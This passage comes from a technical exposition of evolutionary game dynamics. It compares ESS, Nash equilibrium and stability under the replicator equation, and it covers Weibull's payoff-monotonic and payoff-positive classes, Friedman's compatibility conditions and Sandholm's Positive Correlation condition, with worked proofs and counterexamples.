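The real part is negative, so z is asymptotically stable. The imaginary part makes the population spiral around z about once every 5 units of time, and its deviation from z shrinks by about 43% with each circuit. Weibull adds that z attracts every interior trajectory, not just those that start nearby.

But z is not an ESS. Strategy 3 earns 4 against itself, while a group mixed in the proportions of z earns only (40 + 28)/18 = 68/18, or about 3.78, against it. Now move a fraction ε of a population at z over to strategy 3. All strategies earned the same before the move, so only the encounters with the newcomers make a difference, and the mixed group ends up earning less than the population average by

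ε²(4 − 68/18) = 2ε²/9.

This holds however small ε is, so there are states arbitrarily near z at which z does worse than the average.

After the influx, strategy 3 earns more than the average, but strategy 2 earns even more because it gets 5 against each newcomer. Strategy 2 therefore spreads, which helps strategy 1, and the population eventually returns to its earlier state. The ESS condition compares z, as a fixed mixture, with the rest of the population, whereas under the replicator equation the three pure strategies grow and shrink separately.

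The mixture z would matter if individuals could inherit it, each randomising in its proportions. In a population made up only of these randomisers and users of strategy 3, the users of strategy 3 earn 2p/9 more, where p is their share of the population, so they take over completely. Ross Cressman and others proved more generally that a state is an ESS exactly when the population's average behaviour returns to it under the replicator equation for every finite collection of inherited strategies, pure or mixed, that can produce it. The ESS is a stricter requirement than asymptotic stability because it must resist more kinds of mutant.

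In the hypercycle, a chemical model, self-copying molecules form a ring and each speeds up the copying of the next. Hofbauer et al. found that the mixed equilibrium of this model can attract every interior trajectory without being an ESS. With three molecules, it always attracts every interior trajectory, but it is an ESS only if the square roots of the three rate constants could be the sides of a triangle. Rate constants of 1, 1 and 9 fail this test because their square roots are 1, 1 and 3, and 1 + 1 is less than 3. With four molecules, the equilibrium still attracts every interior trajectory but is never an ESS.

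*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a family of games in which an interior equilibrium can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. The payoff rows are (0, 2 − α, 4), (6, 0, −4) and (−2, 8 − α, 0), where α is a parameter. The interior equilibrium is an ESS when α is between −16 and 3.5, asymptotically stable but not an ESS when α is between 3.5 and 6.5, and unstable when α is above 6.5.

In two-strategy games there is no gap. There the ESS inequality for a state z reduces to

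(z_1 − x_1)(F_1(x) − F_2(x)) > 0,

so strategy 1 must earn more than strategy 2 when its share is below z_1 and less when its share is above. Those are precisely the conditions under which the replicator equation moves the population towards z. The two concepts also coincide in matrix games where both partners always receive the same payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in such games the stable states are the strict local maxima of the average payoff.

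A state is neutrally stable, a weaker condition than being an ESS, if it earns at least the population average at every state near it. P then never falls nearby, so the state is Lyapunov stable. The even split in Rock–Paper–Scissors is neutrally stable because it earns exactly the average everywhere. Lyapunov stability does not imply neutral stability, however. In Weibull's game, z is asymptotically stable although it earns less than the average at some states near it.

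### Li and Kendall's missing equilibria

Li and Kendall (2015), in *On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States*, argue that the folk theorem leaves out a class of equilibria. In their main example, two prisoners face the police, whose payoff is minus the sum of the prisoners' payoffs. In a single round, both prisoners defect and lose 3 each, and the police gain 6. If the game repeats forever, the prisoners can cooperate in every round and punish any defection by defecting from then on. Everyone then earns 0, which is the lowest payoff the prisoners can force on the police. The theorem that Li and Kendall start from covers only outcomes in which every player earns more than the minimum the others can force on them. They call an equilibrium type-k when k players coordinate in this way and could not gain by deviating together.

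The example works, but it concerns the folk theorem for repeated games, not the evolutionary one. Li and Kendall cite Cressman's 2003 book and a 2014 article by Cressman and Yi Tao, which Chen and colleagues cite for the evolutionary theorem, but then state and extend the repeated-games theorem. Their abstract mentions the replicator equation, but their analysis contains no population dynamic. They call their result a supplement, and it does not correct even the repeated-games theorem, because the theorem as they state it guarantees that certain payoffs are possible in equilibrium without excluding others.

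The claim about evolutionarily stable states is weaker still. By Li and Kendall's own stability test, a type-k equilibrium is unstable unless it is already an equilibrium of the single round. Trigger strategies also have the familiar problem that a population cooperating under threat of punishment is not an ESS, because unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much in any mix of the two.

Claims 1 to 4 still hold here, because any finite list of strategies for a repeated game between agents in the same role defines an ordinary population game when F gives the strategies' average payoffs.

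The evolutionary folk theorem leaves open what happens to populations that never settle. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) describes the long-run behaviour of game dynamics as very difficult to determine, even for the replicator equation.

### Which implications hold

The table lists the implications between these properties under the replicator equation, with a counterexample for each one that fails.

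| If a state is… | …must it be… | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | a rest point? | Yes | Claim 1 |
| a rest point | Nash? | No | Universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Lyapunov stable | Nash? | Yes | Claim 2 |
| Nash | Lyapunov stable? | No | (2/3, 1/3) in the coordination game |
| the limit of an interior trajectory | Nash? | Yes | Claim 3 |
| Nash | the limit of an interior trajectory? | No | Second corner when F = (x_1, 0) |
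| the limit of every interior trajectory | Lyapunov stable? | No | First corner when F = (x_2, 2x_3, x_3) |
| Lyapunov stable | asymptotically stable? | No | Even split in Rock–Paper–Scissors |
| strict | asymptotically stable? | Yes | Claim 4 |
| asymptotically stable | strict? | No | Even split in Hawk–Dove |
| strict | an ESS? | Yes | The prevailing strategy still earns most nearby |
| an ESS | asymptotically stable? | Yes | The product P rises nearby |
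| asymptotically stable | an ESS? | No | (3/18, 8/18, 7/18) in Weibull's game |
| neutrally stable | Lyapunov stable? | Yes | The product P never falls nearby |
| Lyapunov stable | neutrally stable? | No | (3/18, 8/18, 7/18) in Weibull's game |

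## Weibull's classes of selection dynamics

The proofs of Claims 2 and 3 need only two properties of the replicator equation. A better strategy that is missing from a rest point grows exponentially once a few agents use it, and strategies in use never die out completely. In his 1995 textbook, Weibull showed that almost all of the theorem holds for a large family of equations with these properties. This matters most outside biology, because nobody knows exactly how people or firms copy each other, and small changes to a model of imitation lead to different equations.

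### Per-capita growth rates and payoffs

Weibull starts from dynamics of the form

dx_i/dt = x_i g_i(x),

where g_i(x) is the per-capita growth rate of strategy i. He assumes that the rates are Lipschitz continuous and that their average over the population, the sum of x_i g_i(x), is always zero, so that the shares continue to add up to one. The replicator equation is the case g_i(x) = F_i(x) − F̄(x). As under the replicator equation, an unused strategy stays unused and a strategy in use never quite disappears. Weibull calls these selection dynamics, because they only select among behaviours that are already present. The rate g_i(x) is defined even when nobody uses strategy i. It is then the rate at which a first small group of users would multiply.

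Nothing so far connects growth to payoffs, and the worst strategy could be the one that spreads. Weibull considers three possible connections, each of which has to hold at every state:

- A dynamic is payoff monotonic if per-capita growth rates have the same order as payoffs: g_i(x) > g_j(x) exactly when F_i(x) > F_j(x).
- It is payoff-positive if every strategy that earns more than average has a positive per-capita growth rate, every strategy that earns less has a negative one, and every strategy that earns exactly the average has a rate of zero.
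- It is weakly payoff-positive if, whenever some strategies earn more than average, at least one of them has a positive per-capita growth rate.

Suppose three strategies have equal shares and earn 3, 2 and 0, for an average of 5/3. The table shows which conditions various growth rates meet at this state.

| Per-capita growth rates | Monotonic? | Positive? | Weakly positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 (replicator equation) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
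| 0.2, 0.4, −0.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.12, −0.22, −0.89 | Yes | No | Yes |
| −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | No | No | No |

In the second row, both strategies that earn more than average grow, but the one earning 2 grows faster than the one earning 3. The third row comes from a rule of imitation in Weibull's book. Agents reconsider their strategies at a constant rate, and each picks someone to copy with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that person's payoff. This gives

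g_i(x) = e^{F_i(x)} / (x_1e^{F_1(x)} + … + x_ne^{F_n(x)}) − 1.

Under this rule, a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate. But the strategy earning 2 shrinks even though it earns more than average, because the best strategy's weight of 20.1 raises the mean weight to 9.5, above its own weight of 7.4. In the fourth row, the best strategy shrinks and the worst one grows, yet the rates still meet the weakest condition because the strategy earning 2 grows.

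Every payoff-positive dynamic is weakly payoff-positive by definition. Every payoff monotonic dynamic is also weakly payoff-positive. To see why, suppose that some strategy earns more than average at x. If all strategies in use earn the same, monotonicity gives them the same per-capita growth rate, which must be zero because the rates average to zero. Any strategy that earns more must be unused, and it has a higher, and so positive, rate. If the strategies in use earn different amounts, the best of them earns more than average and has the highest rate among them. This rate is positive because their rates differ and average to zero.

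With only two strategies, a strategy earns more than average exactly when it earns more than the other one. The three conditions therefore agree at every mixed state where the payoffs differ, and the population moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation, though perhaps at a different speed.

### Proving Claims 2 to 4 without the replicator equation

For Claim 2, let z be a rest point of a weakly payoff-positive dynamic, and suppose z is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some strategy earns more than average at z, so by weak payoff positivity, some strategy k has g_k(z) > 0. Strategy k must be unused at z, because every strategy in use at a rest point has a per-capita growth rate of zero.

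Since g_k is continuous and positive at z, there are a positive number a and a neighbourhood O of z such that g_k(x) ≥ a throughout O. As in the earlier proof, any trajectory that starts in O with some users of strategy k eventually leaves O, so z is not Lyapunov stable. In the replicator proof, any strategy earning more than average at z could serve as k. Here some of those strategies, including the best one, may not grow, but one that does is enough for the proof.

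Claim 3 follows from the same exponential growth of strategy k, as it did for the replicator equation. These two proofs compare payoffs only at z and use continuity of the growth rates, but not of the payoffs.

Claim 2 can fail if growth rates are not continuous. Suppose strategies 2 and 3 always earn 1, strategy 1 always earns 0, and almost everyone uses strategy 1. Suppose also that whichever of strategies 2 and 3 has the smaller share grows at a per-capita rate of 1 while the other shrinks at a rate of 5, with strategy 1 making up the rest of the population. At every such state, at least one strategy earning more than average has a positive growth rate. But the shares of strategies 2 and 3 soon become equal, and then they alternate between growing and shrinking. In the limit of instant switching, both shrink at a rate of 2, and the population returns to strategy 1, the worst strategy.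 Continuity rules this out because a strategy with a positive growth rate at the state where everyone uses strategy 1 must also have a positive rate at all nearby states.

For Claim 4, let e_k be a strict equilibrium. Near e_k, the average payoff is close to what strategy k earns, and every other strategy earns distinctly less. Strategy k is thus the only one that earns more than average at nearby states other than e_k, so weak payoff positivity requires g_k(x) > 0 there. Its share x_k therefore rises along every nearby trajectory, which makes e_k Lyapunov stable. If x_k levelled off below 1, the trajectory would stay in a closed region where x_kg_k(x) is continuous and positive. Then x_kg_k(x) would have a positive minimum in that region, and x_k would grow past the supposed limit. So x_k tends to 1, and e_k is asymptotically stable. Weibull proves this claim in his chapter on several populations,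 and the argument for one population is the same.

The general proof does not establish how fast the population converges. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the second section, multiplying every per-capita growth rate in the replicator equation by the share of cooperators keeps the dynamic weakly payoff-positive. But cooperators then take about 900 units of time to fall from 1% to 0.1% of the population, instead of about 2.3.

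### Nash equilibria that are not at rest

Claim 1 is the exception. A state is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no strategy earns more than average. Weak payoff positivity restricts growth rates only when some strategy earns more than average, so it does not restrict them at a Nash equilibrium, and the population may move away from that equilibrium.

Weibull's example has two populations with two strategies each. Members of one population gain by matching what the other population does, while members of the other earn the same whatever happens. If the indifferent population drifts towards its first strategy, the only rest points are the four states in which each population uses a single strategy. Yet the game has a whole continuum of Nash equilibria. One population is enough to make the same point. If two strategies always earn the same payoff, every state is a Nash equilibrium, but the equation

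dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)

satisfies the condition and takes every mixed population to the first corner.

Both examples depend on ties that a small change in payoffs would remove. In Hawk–Dove, weak payoff positivity requires Hawks to increase when they are less than half the population and decrease when they are more, so by continuity their growth rate must be zero at one half. Rock–Paper–Scissors has states arbitrarily close to the even split where only Rock earns more than average. Rock's per-capita growth rate is positive in those states, so by continuity it cannot be negative at the even split. The same holds for Paper and Scissors. Since the three rates average to zero at the even split, all three must be zero there.

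Claim 1 holds for every payoff-monotonic or payoff-positive dynamic, even in games with ties. All strategies in use at a Nash equilibrium earn the average payoff. Under payoff positivity, any strategy that earns the average has a growth rate of zero. Under monotonicity, strategies with equal payoffs have the same growth rate, which must be zero here because growth rates average to zero across the population. Under either condition, the rest points are exactly the restricted equilibria, as they are under the replicator equation.

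### Nachbar, Samuelson and Zhang, and Friedman

Weibull built on several papers from the early 1990s that used different names for similar conditions. Nachbar called payoff monotonicity "relative monotonicity" and payoff positivity "sign-preserving". Weibull credits Nachbar with extending Claims 2 and 3 to payoff monotonic dynamics, and Weibull himself found a weaker condition that covered both of Nachbar's. Nachbar also showed that populations converge under every dynamic in his class if the game can be reduced to a single outcome by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. He obtained a similar result for deleting weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, but only for games that are small in a sense he defines.

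Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang (1992) studied a stricter condition, aggregate monotonicity, which extends the ordering of growth rates to mixtures of strategies. If one mixture earns more than another, its per-capita growth rate, averaged over the mixture, must also be higher. They showed that this leaves almost no freedom. With one population, the rates must be

g_i(x) = λ(x)(F_i(x) − F̄(x)),

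where λ(x) is positive. The population then follows the same paths as under the replicator equation and only its speed can differ. Aggregate monotonic dynamics are both payoff monotonic and payoff-positive.

Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, wanted a theory for economists, who can seldom specify exactly how agents learn. He called a dynamic compatible with a game if fitter strategies increase relative to less fit ones, and gave two versions of the requirement:

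- Under order compatibility, the growth rates V_i(x) of the strategies in use have the same order as their payoffs, and unused strategies stay unused.
- Under weak compatibility, the population is at rest exactly when all strategies in use earn the same. Otherwise the sum of V_i(x)F_i(x) over all strategies is positive. Geometrically, the velocity makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the vector of payoffs.

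Weak compatibility combines Positive Correlation with a condition on rest points. Every order-compatible dynamic is weakly compatible, because growth rates that sum to zero and have the same order as payoffs are positively correlated with payoffs.

Friedman's definitions use absolute rather than per-capita growth rates, and this changes which dynamics qualify. The replicator equation is not order compatible, because a rare strategy can earn the most and still gain share slowly. Friedman includes it by also allowing the ordering to apply to per-capita rates, which gives Weibull's payoff monotonicity. Conversely, one of Friedman's main examples, the linear dynamic, falls outside Weibull's family. In this dynamic, the growth rate of a strategy in use is its payoff minus the simple average of the payoffs of all strategies in use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gives dc/dt = −(1 + c)/2, so cooperators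 who start at 99% of the population die out after about 1.4 units of time, whereas under Weibull's equations their share could never reach zero.

Friedman proved that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of every compatible dynamic, and that every interior rest point is a Nash equilibrium. He also stated that asymptotically stable states are Nash equilibria under weak compatibility, but his proof assumes that the best strategies grow faster than the others, so it establishes the result only under order compatibility. Weibull's version, Claim 2, is stronger in one respect because it requires only Lyapunov stability.

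Friedman was more sceptical of evolutionarily stable states. He gave the game

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | −5 | 34 | −29 |
| Strategy 2 | −26 | −5 | 31 |
| Strategy 3 | 31 | −29 | −2 |

in which the even split is an ESS. If u and v are the deviations of the first two shares from one third, a group divided evenly earns 9(u² + v²) more than the population average. Under the replicator equation the population therefore returns to the even split after a small disturbance. But the order of three different payoffs determines the direction of motion only to within an arc of 60 degrees when the states are drawn as an equilateral triangle. By always choosing directions near the outer edge of this arc, Friedman constructed an order-compatible dynamic that spirals away from the ESS. Near the even split the shares are almost equal, so per-capita growth rates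 are nearly proportional to growth rates, and a payoff monotonic dynamic can do the same. The version of Claim 4 with an ESS in place of a strict equilibrium therefore does not extend to Weibull's classes.

### Dominated strategies and convex monotonicity

No strictly dominated strategy is used at a Nash equilibrium. By Claim 3, such strategies therefore disappear whenever an interior trajectory of a weakly payoff-positive dynamic converges. If the trajectory does not converge, even payoff monotonicity is not always enough to eliminate them.

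Monotonicity is enough to eliminate a pure strategy j when another pure strategy i strictly dominates it. Then g_i(x) exceeds g_j(x) at every state, and by continuity the gap never falls below some positive number. The ratio x_j/x_i therefore shrinks exponentially, so x_j tends to zero, as Nachbar showed. But if only a mixture strictly dominates a strategy, monotonicity does not guarantee that the strategy's growth rate is ever below the weighted average growth rate of the pure strategies in the mixture.

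Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found the condition that closes this gap. A dynamic is convex monotonic if, for every mixture p and pure strategy j,

Σ p_iF_i(x) > F_j(x) implies Σ p_ig_i(x) > g_j(x).

Payoff monotonicity is the special case in which p is also pure. If p strictly dominates j, the difference between the two sides on the right is again at least some positive number ε at every state. Along an interior trajectory, the quantity

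w = Σ p_i ln x_i − ln x_j

therefore grows at a rate of at least ε and tends to infinity. Since the first term is never positive, ln x_j must tend to minus infinity, and strategy j dies out.

The name comes from dynamics in which per-capita growth depends on payoffs through a single increasing function f:

g_i(x) = f(F_i(x)) − Σ x_jf(F_j(x)).

Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, explains that such a dynamic is convex monotonic exactly when f is convex. If f is convex, a mixture of strategies with different payoffs grows at least as fast as a pure strategy whose payoff equals the mixture's average. If f is linear, the dynamic is the replicator equation up to a constant factor in speed. Imitation with exponential weights is also convex monotonic, because its growth rates are those for f(u) = e^u times a positive factor common to all strategies. It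 therefore eliminates strictly dominated strategies, even though a strategy that earns more than average can shrink under it.

Hofbauer and Weibull also proved a partial converse. If growth rates are functions of current payoffs but violate convex monotonicity, then in some games a strictly dominated strategy survives from a large set of interior starting points. They therefore call convex monotonicity "essentially necessary". The converse does not cover dynamics whose growth rates depend on the population state in other ways.

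Their construction adds a fourth strategy to Rock–Paper–Scissors. One set of payoffs that works is

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Strategy 2 | 1.3 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Strategy 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

An even mixture of the first three strategies earns 0.1 against everything, so it strictly dominates strategy 4, and the replicator equation eliminates strategy 4 from every interior start. If each payoff u instead contributes f(u) = 1 − e^{−u} to growth, which is increasing but concave, a win contributes f(1.3) = 0.73 and a loss f(−1) = −1.72, so a loss reduces growth by more than a win increases it. From many starting points the first three strategies now cycle outwards, and the population spends long periods with almost everyone using the same one of them. Users of that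 strategy earn nothing against each other, while strategy 4 earns 0.01 against them and so spreads. The population ends up moving ever more slowly past three states in turn, in each of which one of the first three strategies has 10/11 of the population and strategy 4 has the remaining 1/11. Strategy 4 survives even though the even mixture would always earn more, because individuals inherit or copy only single strategies, not mixtures.

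The outcome still depends on where the population starts. When it is close to an even split of the first three strategies, payoffs differ so little that f is almost linear, and strategy 4 can die out as it does under the replicator equation.

As a counterpart to the positive result, Viossat proved that if f is concave, a pure strategy that strictly dominates a mixture eliminates it, meaning that at least one of the mixture's strategies is always close to extinction in the long run. Only a linear f guarantees both kinds of elimination. In *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, Bernergård and Mohlin give conditions under which payoff monotonic dynamics also select against strategies ruled out by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated ones. They apply these conditions to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

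## What Positive Correlation requires

Positive Correlation (PC) restricts growth rates instead of the per-capita rates used in Weibull's classes, so it also covers dynamics in which agents take up unused strategies. It consists of a single inequality:

if V(x) ≠ 0, then V_1(x)F_1(x) + … + V_n(x)F_n(x) > 0.

A dynamic satisfies PC if this holds at every state of every population game. The inequality places no restriction on a population at rest, so a dynamic under which nobody ever switches satisfies PC trivially.

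Sandholm (2005) shows why some condition of this kind is necessary by running the replicator equation backwards (*Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*). The reversed equation has the same rest points and still has exactly one trajectory from each starting state, but populations move away from strict equilibria instead of towards them. Reversing time changes the sign of every growth rate, and therefore of the sum in PC, so the original equation satisfies PC and the reversed one violates it.

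### Angles and covariances

Growth rates sum to zero, so adding a constant c to every payoff changes the sum in PC by c(V_1 + … + V_n) = 0, and only differences between payoffs matter. Friedman gives an example of what could go wrong without the zero-sum condition. The numbers −3, −2 and −1 are in the same order as the payoffs 1, 2 and 3, but the sum of the pairwise products is −10. These numbers cannot be growth rates, since they sum to −6. Subtracting their mean gives −1, 0 and 1, which can be growth rates, and the sum of the products is then 2.

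The sum in PC is the dot product of the velocity and the vector of payoffs. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so PC requires this angle to be acute whenever the population moves. The general level of payoffs affects the size of the angle but not whether it is acute. Subtracting the simple average of all n payoffs from each payoff removes this effect and gives what Sandholm calls the projected payoff vector. This vector has the same dot product with the velocity as the original payoffs, again because growth rates sum to zero. With three strategies, it also lies in the plane of the triangle of states, so one can draw both it and the velocity as arrows on the triangle.

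The name of the condition comes from a statistical reading. Pick one of the n strategies at random, each with probability 1/n. Its expected growth rate is zero, so the covariance between growth rate and payoff is

(1/n)(V_1F_1 + … + V_nF_n) − 0 × (average of the n payoffs),

which is positive exactly when the sum in PC is. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. As Sandholm (2012), in *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, shows, this is the cosine of the angle between the velocity and the projected payoff vector, because each standard deviation is the length of the corresponding vector divided by √n. If all strategies earn the same, the correlation is undefined, but the sum is zero and PC requires the population to be at rest.

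The sum gives a strategy that nobody uses as much weight as one that 90% of the population uses, yet it does not depend on how finely one divides up the strategies. If one strategy is split into two identical copies, both earn the original's payoff and their growth rates add up to the original's, so the sum is unchanged.

There is also a version that weights strategies by their population shares. It applies when every strategy that is growing or shrinking is in use, so that V_i = x_ig_i, where g_i is the per-capita growth rate. Now pick an individual at random instead of a strategy. The individual uses strategy i with probability x_i, and the expected per-capita growth rate is the sum of x_ig_i, which is the sum of the V_i and hence zero. The covariance between per-capita growth rate and payoff is therefore

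Σ x_ig_iF_i − 0 × F̄ = Σ V_iF_i.

This time the covariance is the sum in PC itself, with no factor of 1/n.

For the replicator equation, g_i = F_i − F̄, and the sum becomes

Σ x_i(F_i − F̄)F_i = Σ x_i(F_i − F̄)²,

the variance of payoffs across individuals. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all strategies in use earn the same, in which case the population is at rest. The replicator equation therefore satisfies PC.

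In the first section's example, with shares of 1%, 50% and 49% and payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the variance of payoffs and the sum of growth rates times payoffs are both 1.03. Across individuals, the correlation between per-capita growth and payoff is 1, as it always is under the replicator equation when payoffs differ. Across strategies, the correlation between growth rate and payoff is only about 0.68.

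The weights matter when the condition uses per-capita rates. Friedman allowed a version of his condition that multiplies each strategy's per-capita rate by its payoff and adds the products without weights. Unweighted per-capita rates need not sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every payoff can change the sign of the result. In the example just given, the unweighted sum is about 9.8. If every strategy earned 10 less, the sum would be about −9.3, although the replicator equation would move the population in exactly the same way.

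The sum is also the rate at which the average payoff would rise if each strategy's payoff stayed fixed. Payoffs usually change as the population moves, so the average can fall even when the sum is positive, as it does when Hawks spread among Doves. With 10% Hawks, the shift towards Hawks under the replicator equation would raise the average at a rate of 0.058 if payoffs stayed fixed, but the extra Hawks lower everyone's payoff, which reduces the average at a rate of 0.086.

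### Why Nash equilibria must be at rest

Claim 1 follows from PC and the limits on where a population can go. Growth rates sum to zero, and an unused strategy cannot have a negative one. Let x be a Nash equilibrium and let M be the highest payoff available there. Then

Σ V_iF_i = Σ V_i(F_i − M).

A strategy in use earns M, so its term on the right is zero. An unused strategy earns at most M and its growth rate is at least zero, so its term is zero or negative. The sum is therefore not positive, and by PC the population must be at rest.

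Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, argues that PC rules out movement at a Nash equilibrium. Only strategies in use can lose share, and all of those earn the highest payoff there. Any movement would therefore shift players from the best strategies to strategies that are no better, but PC requires growth to go with higher payoffs.

The geometric proof is even shorter. From a state x, a population can move only in the direction of some other state y, that is, along a positive multiple of y − x. A state x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

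(y − x) · F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y,

because no group of newcomers, however they spread themselves over the strategies, could then earn more than the population average. Every feasible direction thus makes a right or obtuse angle with the payoff vector. PC allows only acute angles, so no direction is left.

At universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the population could move only towards cooperation. Cooperators earn 0 there and defectors 1, so if the share of cooperators grew at a rate v, the sum would be −v. At the even split in Hawk–Dove, the population could move either way, but both strategies earn 1/2, so the sum would be zero.

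The argument also works when strategies tie, the case in which weak payoff positivity did not imply Claim 1. If two strategies always earn the same payoff, PC rules out the previous section's equation dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1), because the sum is zero at every state. The proof does not require the dynamic to be continuous.

Under PC, a population can stay at rest without being at a Nash equilibrium. For example, the replicator equation satisfies PC but leaves a population made up entirely of cooperators at rest in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

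### How little the condition demands

Suppose three strategies earn 3, 2 and 0 and their growth rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The best strategy is shrinking, but the sum is

(−0.1)(3) + (0.3)(2) + (−0.2)(0) = 0.3,

so PC holds. The correlation is 0.3/(0.374 × 2.160), or about 0.37, and the angle between the velocity and the projected payoffs is about 68 degrees. These growth rates could come from two flows of agents. Some leave strategy 1 for strategy 2 at a rate of 0.1 and lose 1 each, while others leave strategy 3 for strategy 2 at a rate of 0.2 and gain 2 each. The gains come to 0.4 and the losses to 0.1, and PC requires only that gains exceed losses overall.

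Positive Correlation does not require the best strategy always to grow, and Sandholm defends this leniency. He considers such a requirement a substantial assumption when almost everyone already uses the best strategy and the alternatives earn only slightly less, since a few agents may well drift to one of them.

With only two strategies, PC determines the direction in which the population moves. If strategy 1 grows at rate v, strategy 2 grows at −v, so the sum of growth rates times payoffs is v(F_1 − F_2). PC requires this sum to be positive whenever the population moves, so the better strategy must grow. Dynamics that satisfy PC can differ only in how fast the population moves and where it stops.

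With three strategies, PC allows a half-plane of directions, all those within 90 degrees of the projected payoff vector. When payoffs are 3, 2 and 0 and every strategy is in use, the best strategy shrinks along 41 of the 180 degrees that PC allows, and the worst one grows along another 19. The two cannot happen together, because share would then move only from better strategies to worse ones, making the sum of payoffs times growth rates negative. With four strategies, both can happen at once. If payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and growth rates are −0.1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, the best strategy shrinks and the worst grows, but the sum is 0.6 because of the large shift from the third strategy to the second.

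Conditions on the order of growth rates become stricter relative to PC as strategies are added. When three strategies are in use and earn different payoffs, PC allows half of all directions of motion, while Friedman's order compatibility allows one sixth. With five such strategies, PC still allows half, but order compatibility allows only 1/120.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors with equal stakes, Positive Correlation (PC) does not determine whether the population moves toward the even split or away from it. At every other state, the payoff vector is at right angles to the line from that state to the even split. PC therefore requires the population to move around the even split in the direction of the payoffs, but allows it to move closer or further away at the same time. Inward spirals, outward spirals and the closed loops of the replicator equation all satisfy the condition.

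### Comparison with Weibull's classes

Payoff monotonic and payoff-positive dynamics all satisfy PC. For payoff monotonic ones, Sandholm compares the strategies that are gaining share with those that are losing it. The gainers have positive per-capita growth rates and the losers negative ones, so monotonicity implies that every gainer earns more than every loser. Choose a number c between the lowest payoff among the gainers and the highest among the losers. Since growth rates sum to zero,

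Σ V_iF_i = Σ V_i(F_i − c).

Each gainer's term is the product of two positive factors, and each loser's term is the product of two negative factors, so the sum is positive whenever the population moves.

Under payoff positivity, the same proof works with c set to the average payoff F̄, because gainers earn more than average and losers earn less. It also works under Friedman's order compatibility, because gainers earn more than losers when growth rates are in the same order as payoffs. Friedman gives a longer proof, in which he finds the smallest dot product that two vectors with the same order can have.

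PC can hold even when no payoff level separates the strategies that gain share from those that lose it. In the example with growth rates of −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the strategy earning 2 gains share while those earning 3 and 0 lose it, so the growth rates are neither monotonic nor payoff-positive.

Neither weak payoff positivity nor PC implies the other. In the table's four cases, the three strategies have equal shares, so per-capita growth rates are three times the growth rates.

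| Payoffs | Growth rates | Sum in PC | PC? | Weakly payoff-positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | −0.1, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 3, 2, 0 | −0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.1 | No | Yes |
| 3, 2, 0 | −0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | −0.7 | No | No |

In the second row, only the first strategy earns more than the average of 4/3, and it does not grow, so weak payoff positivity fails. But agents are moving from the worst strategy to the middle one, which is enough for PC. In the third row, the second strategy earns 2, above the average of 5/3, and it grows, so weak payoff positivity holds. But the best strategy is losing share rapidly and most of that share goes to the worst one, so PC fails.

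Each case describes a single state, but the second and third can each be extended to a whole dynamic for a game with constant payoffs. The population follows the replicator equation except near the state of equal shares, where the growth rates blend smoothly into those in the table as the population approaches that state. In the second case, both parts of the blend have a positive sum, so PC holds everywhere. In the third, strategy 2 grows under both parts, so weak payoff positivity holds everywhere.

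Weak payoff positivity restricts growth rates everywhere except at Nash equilibria, whereas PC restricts motion at every state but allows the population to stop anywhere. When a population is at rest because no one uses the best strategy, PC does not distinguish between dynamics in which a few newcomers using that strategy would multiply and those in which they would die out.

### Friedman, Swinkels and Sandholm

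Friedman had already described his weak compatibility in 1991 as a positive correlation between velocity and fitness. He represented the velocities that a condition permits at each state as a cone, a device that the mathematician Stephen Smale introduced in 1976 to study trade. The cone is a half-space for weak compatibility, as it is for PC. But Friedman also required unused strategies to stay unused, which excludes dynamics in which agents discover a missing strategy for themselves. He remarked that one could drop this requirement, which would leave fewer rest points.

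In *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games*, Swinkels (1993) studied what he called myopic adjustment dynamics, which include the replicator equation and simple models of imitation, experimentation and learning. He asked when behaviour that is asymptotically stable under such a dynamic also passes a demanding test of strategic stability devised for fully rational players. As Sandholm explains, Swinkels's condition has the same form as PC except that the sum may be zero while the population is moving. The proof of Claim 1 fails under this weaker inequality, because a population at a Nash equilibrium could drift between strategies that tie for best. Swinkels separately required Nash equilibria to be rest points, though he dropped this requirement for some results.

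Sandholm's 1997 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2001, used the strict inequality and derived Claim 1 from it. It also allowed unused strategies to reappear. For games with several populations, such as buyers and sellers, it summed growth rates times payoffs across all populations and required only the total to be positive. One population could therefore move against its own payoffs if another's sum was large enough, as when the buyers' sum is −0.1 and the sellers' is 0.3. But measuring the sellers' payoffs in units four times as large would reduce their sum to 0.075 and make the total negative, without changing anyone's incentives.

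In 2005 Sandholm required the inequality to hold separately in each population whose state is changing, which removes the dependence on units. Claim 1 holds under both versions, because at a Nash equilibrium no population's sum can be positive.

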